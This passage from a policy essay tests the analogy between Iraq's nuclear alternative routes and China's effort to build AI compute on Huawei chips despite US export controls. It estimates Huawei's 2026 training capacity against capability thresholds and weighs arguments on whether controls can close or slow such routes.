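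The more serious objection is that money cannot buy everything the alternative routes require. The extra inputs Iraq needed were mostly things it had in quantity, such as electricity, labour and natural uranium. Huawei's include high-bandwidth memory, its scarcest component. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated in late 2025 that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's total computing power. He forecast one to two million Huawei chips for 2026, and Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million.

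Whether the Iraqi case carries over also depends on who is paying. Saddam's enrichment programme had one customer and no need to make a profit. An AI company that spends several times as much as its competitors to produce each answer will struggle to win customers in markets where those competitors can sell, but a government could bear that cost for one important project.

### Is a small or late output enough?

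Iraq's planners wanted 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium, and the fifteenth kilogram would have been far more useful to them than the sixteenth. A slow plant could serve this purpose because U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so material collected over five years works as well as material collected over one.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the value of AI varies continuously with how well it performs, like that of combustion engines or aircraft carriers, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even the oldest and crudest one has enormous consequences for international politics. The article adds that AI has many more uses than nuclear technology. It also argues that no input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, because chips leak across borders, other countries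 learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

AI Frontiers concludes that nuclear-style governance will not work for AI. But if the value of AI is continuous, the argument from Iraq is weaker too. A developer with 4% of the leader's computing power is then at a real disadvantage, and controls that keep it there are useful even if an alternative route is open. Being late is also a bigger disadvantage, because a processor that matches the H100 in 2028 will have to compete with others many times faster.

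The contrast is slightly overstated, since a state with one untested bomb is in a weaker position than a state with a hundred warheads, and Iraq was itself building a second plant. But the first few bombs probably produce most of the political effect, while the first few thousand processors have no comparable effect.

Those who accept the fourth premise can reply that a developer may be far behind and still have AI that is good enough for its purposes. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that Soviet technology trailed American technology from the 1970s, yet the Soviet Union remained a dangerous opponent. Similarly, AI Frontiers argues that if slightly older open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have less reason to collect large numbers of the best chips. This reply seems right for something like a drone that recognises vehicles. It is less convincing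 where AI systems compete directly, as in attacking and defending computer networks, because even a modest lead could decide the outcome.

Some dangerous capabilities may also be thresholds. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would be a threat even if much better models existed elsewhere. AI Frontiers takes such risks seriously but thinks they may prove hypothetical. It allows for only one binary effect, which is that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage.

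That example doesn't support the fourth premise. If the advantage goes to whoever arrives first, a developer who arrives late with few processors gains little. The premise holds only if a capability is still worth having for the second or tenth developer to reach it, as nuclear weapons have been for every state that acquired them after the United States.

Such a threshold also has to stay constant. Physics determines roughly how much uranium a given bomb design needs. But the skill needed to break into a network rises as defenders use better AI to repair it, so a late developer might reach last year's level after it has stopped being enough. The knowledge needed to make a known virus is more stable, although vaccines and checks on DNA orders could make it less useful to an attacker.

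### What one year of Huawei's processors could train

Whether Chinese hardware can reach a threshold depends on how much computation the threshold requires. For a rough upper limit, suppose that one developer received every processor Huawei is likely to make in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s). At 35% utilisation, a training run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would perform:

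880,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The imaginary run is nearly five times as large, and more than 100 times as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that set the standard in 2023. Companies now disclose little about their training, so the largest known run may be well below the largest actual one. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic used 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, a little over half of the imaginary run, for a model that was probably Mythos 5.

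In practice, no developer could use Huawei's output this way. The processors leave the factory over a year and go to many customers, who need most of them for experiments and serving users. Even the richest companies avoid committing so much of their hardware to one run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher at Epoch AI says it "would be pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up about half its processors for three months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about twice what Huawei will make for all its customers in 2026.

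More than two-fifths of the hardware also consists of processors with slow memory, which leaves about 500,000 H100-equivalents for training. The assumed 35% utilisation is optimistic, since Huawei's engineers have reported between 19% and 30% for large mixture-of-experts models. With 500,000 H100-equivalents at 20% utilisation, the run would total about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. That is still more than Grok 4's training used, but the processors would have to form one cluster, and nobody has connected nearly that many Ascends.

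A figure for a single site is more realistic. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, all from older Ascend chips. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, it could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the estimate for training GPT-4 and a little under half of that for Grok 4. Epoch AI puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, so Colossus 2 could do the same work in about six days.

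The same assumptions show how long different thresholds would take:

| Operations needed | Horinger alone | Huawei's entire 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 41 days | 4 days |
| 10²⁷ | 1.1 years | 38 days |
| 10²⁸ | 11 years | 1 year |

A single Chinese site can already reach a dangerous capability if it takes 10²⁶ operations, but with current methods Huawei's 2026 processors cannot realistically reach one that takes 10²⁸. Better algorithms would gradually reduce the number of operations needed. A tenfold gain in efficiency, which might take one to three years, would cut a task from 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁶.

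The fourth premise therefore seems true for a fixed threshold at or not far above today's largest training runs, but false for a race to build the best model, because the largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cites expert estimates that training could require millions of processors by 2030, compared with about 25,000 for GPT-4.

### Can governments close the routes in time?

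Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that new gaps will keep appearing. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20s, Nvidia processors designed to stay under American limits. The model beat other leading open models on several tests. Tencent used a mixture of experts, 16-bit numbers and software that splits a model efficiently across many processors. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can overcome hardware limits, and that manufacturers will respond to each new limit with a chip just below it.

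The example supports only part of that conclusion. Tencent used a gap in the rules, but it still depended on Nvidia. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its arithmetic score under the export rules is only about 15% of the H100's. Tencent would have needed six or seven H20s to match one H100 on that score, and the paper does not give the size of Tencent's cluster. Developers with better chips can use the same software methods, some of which came from American companies.

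Their proposed alternative is more useful for the question of thresholds. They want the American government to identify uses of AI that threaten public safety, write tests for those uses, and train models on restricted hardware to see how well the models do. This would give governments measurements instead of guesses, although they would have to repeat the tests as methods improved.

Kemp bases his case against relying on supply controls on a study of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. When the United States designed its nonproliferation policy in the 1950s, centrifuges needed the best manufacturing tools of the day. Ordinary industry later surpassed those requirements, and Kemp concludes that governments can no longer stop a determined state from building centrifuges. He wants them to reduce states' motives for seeking nuclear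 weapons, by reducing threats to their security and making the weapons a source of shame instead of prestige.

Iraq fits Kemp's argument poorly, because its own centrifuge never separated any uranium and the programme made progress only with German help. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, also describe how the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Kemp can answer that more than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and that Iraq's trouble may have been its institutions.

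Kemp's argument is about replication, and it works because the technology being copied doesn't have to improve. A 1960s centrifuge can still make uranium for a bomb. If an H100 were all that anyone ever needed, many countries would probably be able to make one eventually. But developers competing to build the best model need better hardware as the industry advances. Kemp's argument therefore applies much better to reaching a fixed level of AI capability than to competing for the best model.

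Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees with Gupta and colleagues that developers will get around any single point of control. It recommends adding other controls, such as limits on training computation, restrictions on what users can ask powerful models to do, and checks on who rents processors through the cloud. These would make controls on American technology harder to get around, but they would have little effect on a Chinese company that trains and runs its own model on Ascend chips, unless China joined the arrangement.

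Many supporters of controls do not expect them to close every route. McGuire says their purpose is to maximise America's advantage over China. By that standard, controls can succeed even if an alternative route stays open, as long as it remains slow and expensive. Epoch AI thinks the controls have made it harder and more expensive for Huawei to compete but have not stopped its progress. AI Frontiers also accepts that controls can buy time, and asks what governments will do with it.

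The Cold War record gives this view some support. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the official who ran the US Defense Department's export controls estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. Soon afterwards, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The embargo's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Soviet economy's own failings. A delay of a few years is plausible, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that controls on China will weaken over time as they expand and allies lose patience.

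Delay can matter even when the goal is to reach a threshold. Controls on diffusion equipment were one reason Iraq chose calutrons, and the slow progress of the calutrons was one reason it had no bomb when war came in 1991. Nobody planned this, and Saddam could have waited a few years before invading Kuwait. But a state that takes longer to reach a threshold leaves more time for other events to stop it. The fifth premise is therefore too strong, because governments can benefit from slowing a route even though they have often been late to close it.

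### A hidden programme and an advertised one

Iraq buried the power line to Tarmiya, lied to suppliers and told inspectors that the plant made transformers. Huawei publishes the specifications of its processors years ahead and markets its clusters as rivals to Nvidia's. Governments therefore have far more warning than they had in the 1980s. (It is less open about where it gets its memory, and it used a front company to order dies from TSMC.)

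This difference also affects which mistake outsiders are likely to make. Iraq wanted to look harmless, and foreign experts underestimated it. Huawei wants to win customers and benefits if foreign governments decide that controls are pointless, so outsiders are more likely to overestimate it. McGuire thinks this has already happened, and that the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. He calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. That would be more than three times Huawei's likely output for 2026, and it would leave Chinese developers with much less need for an alternative route.
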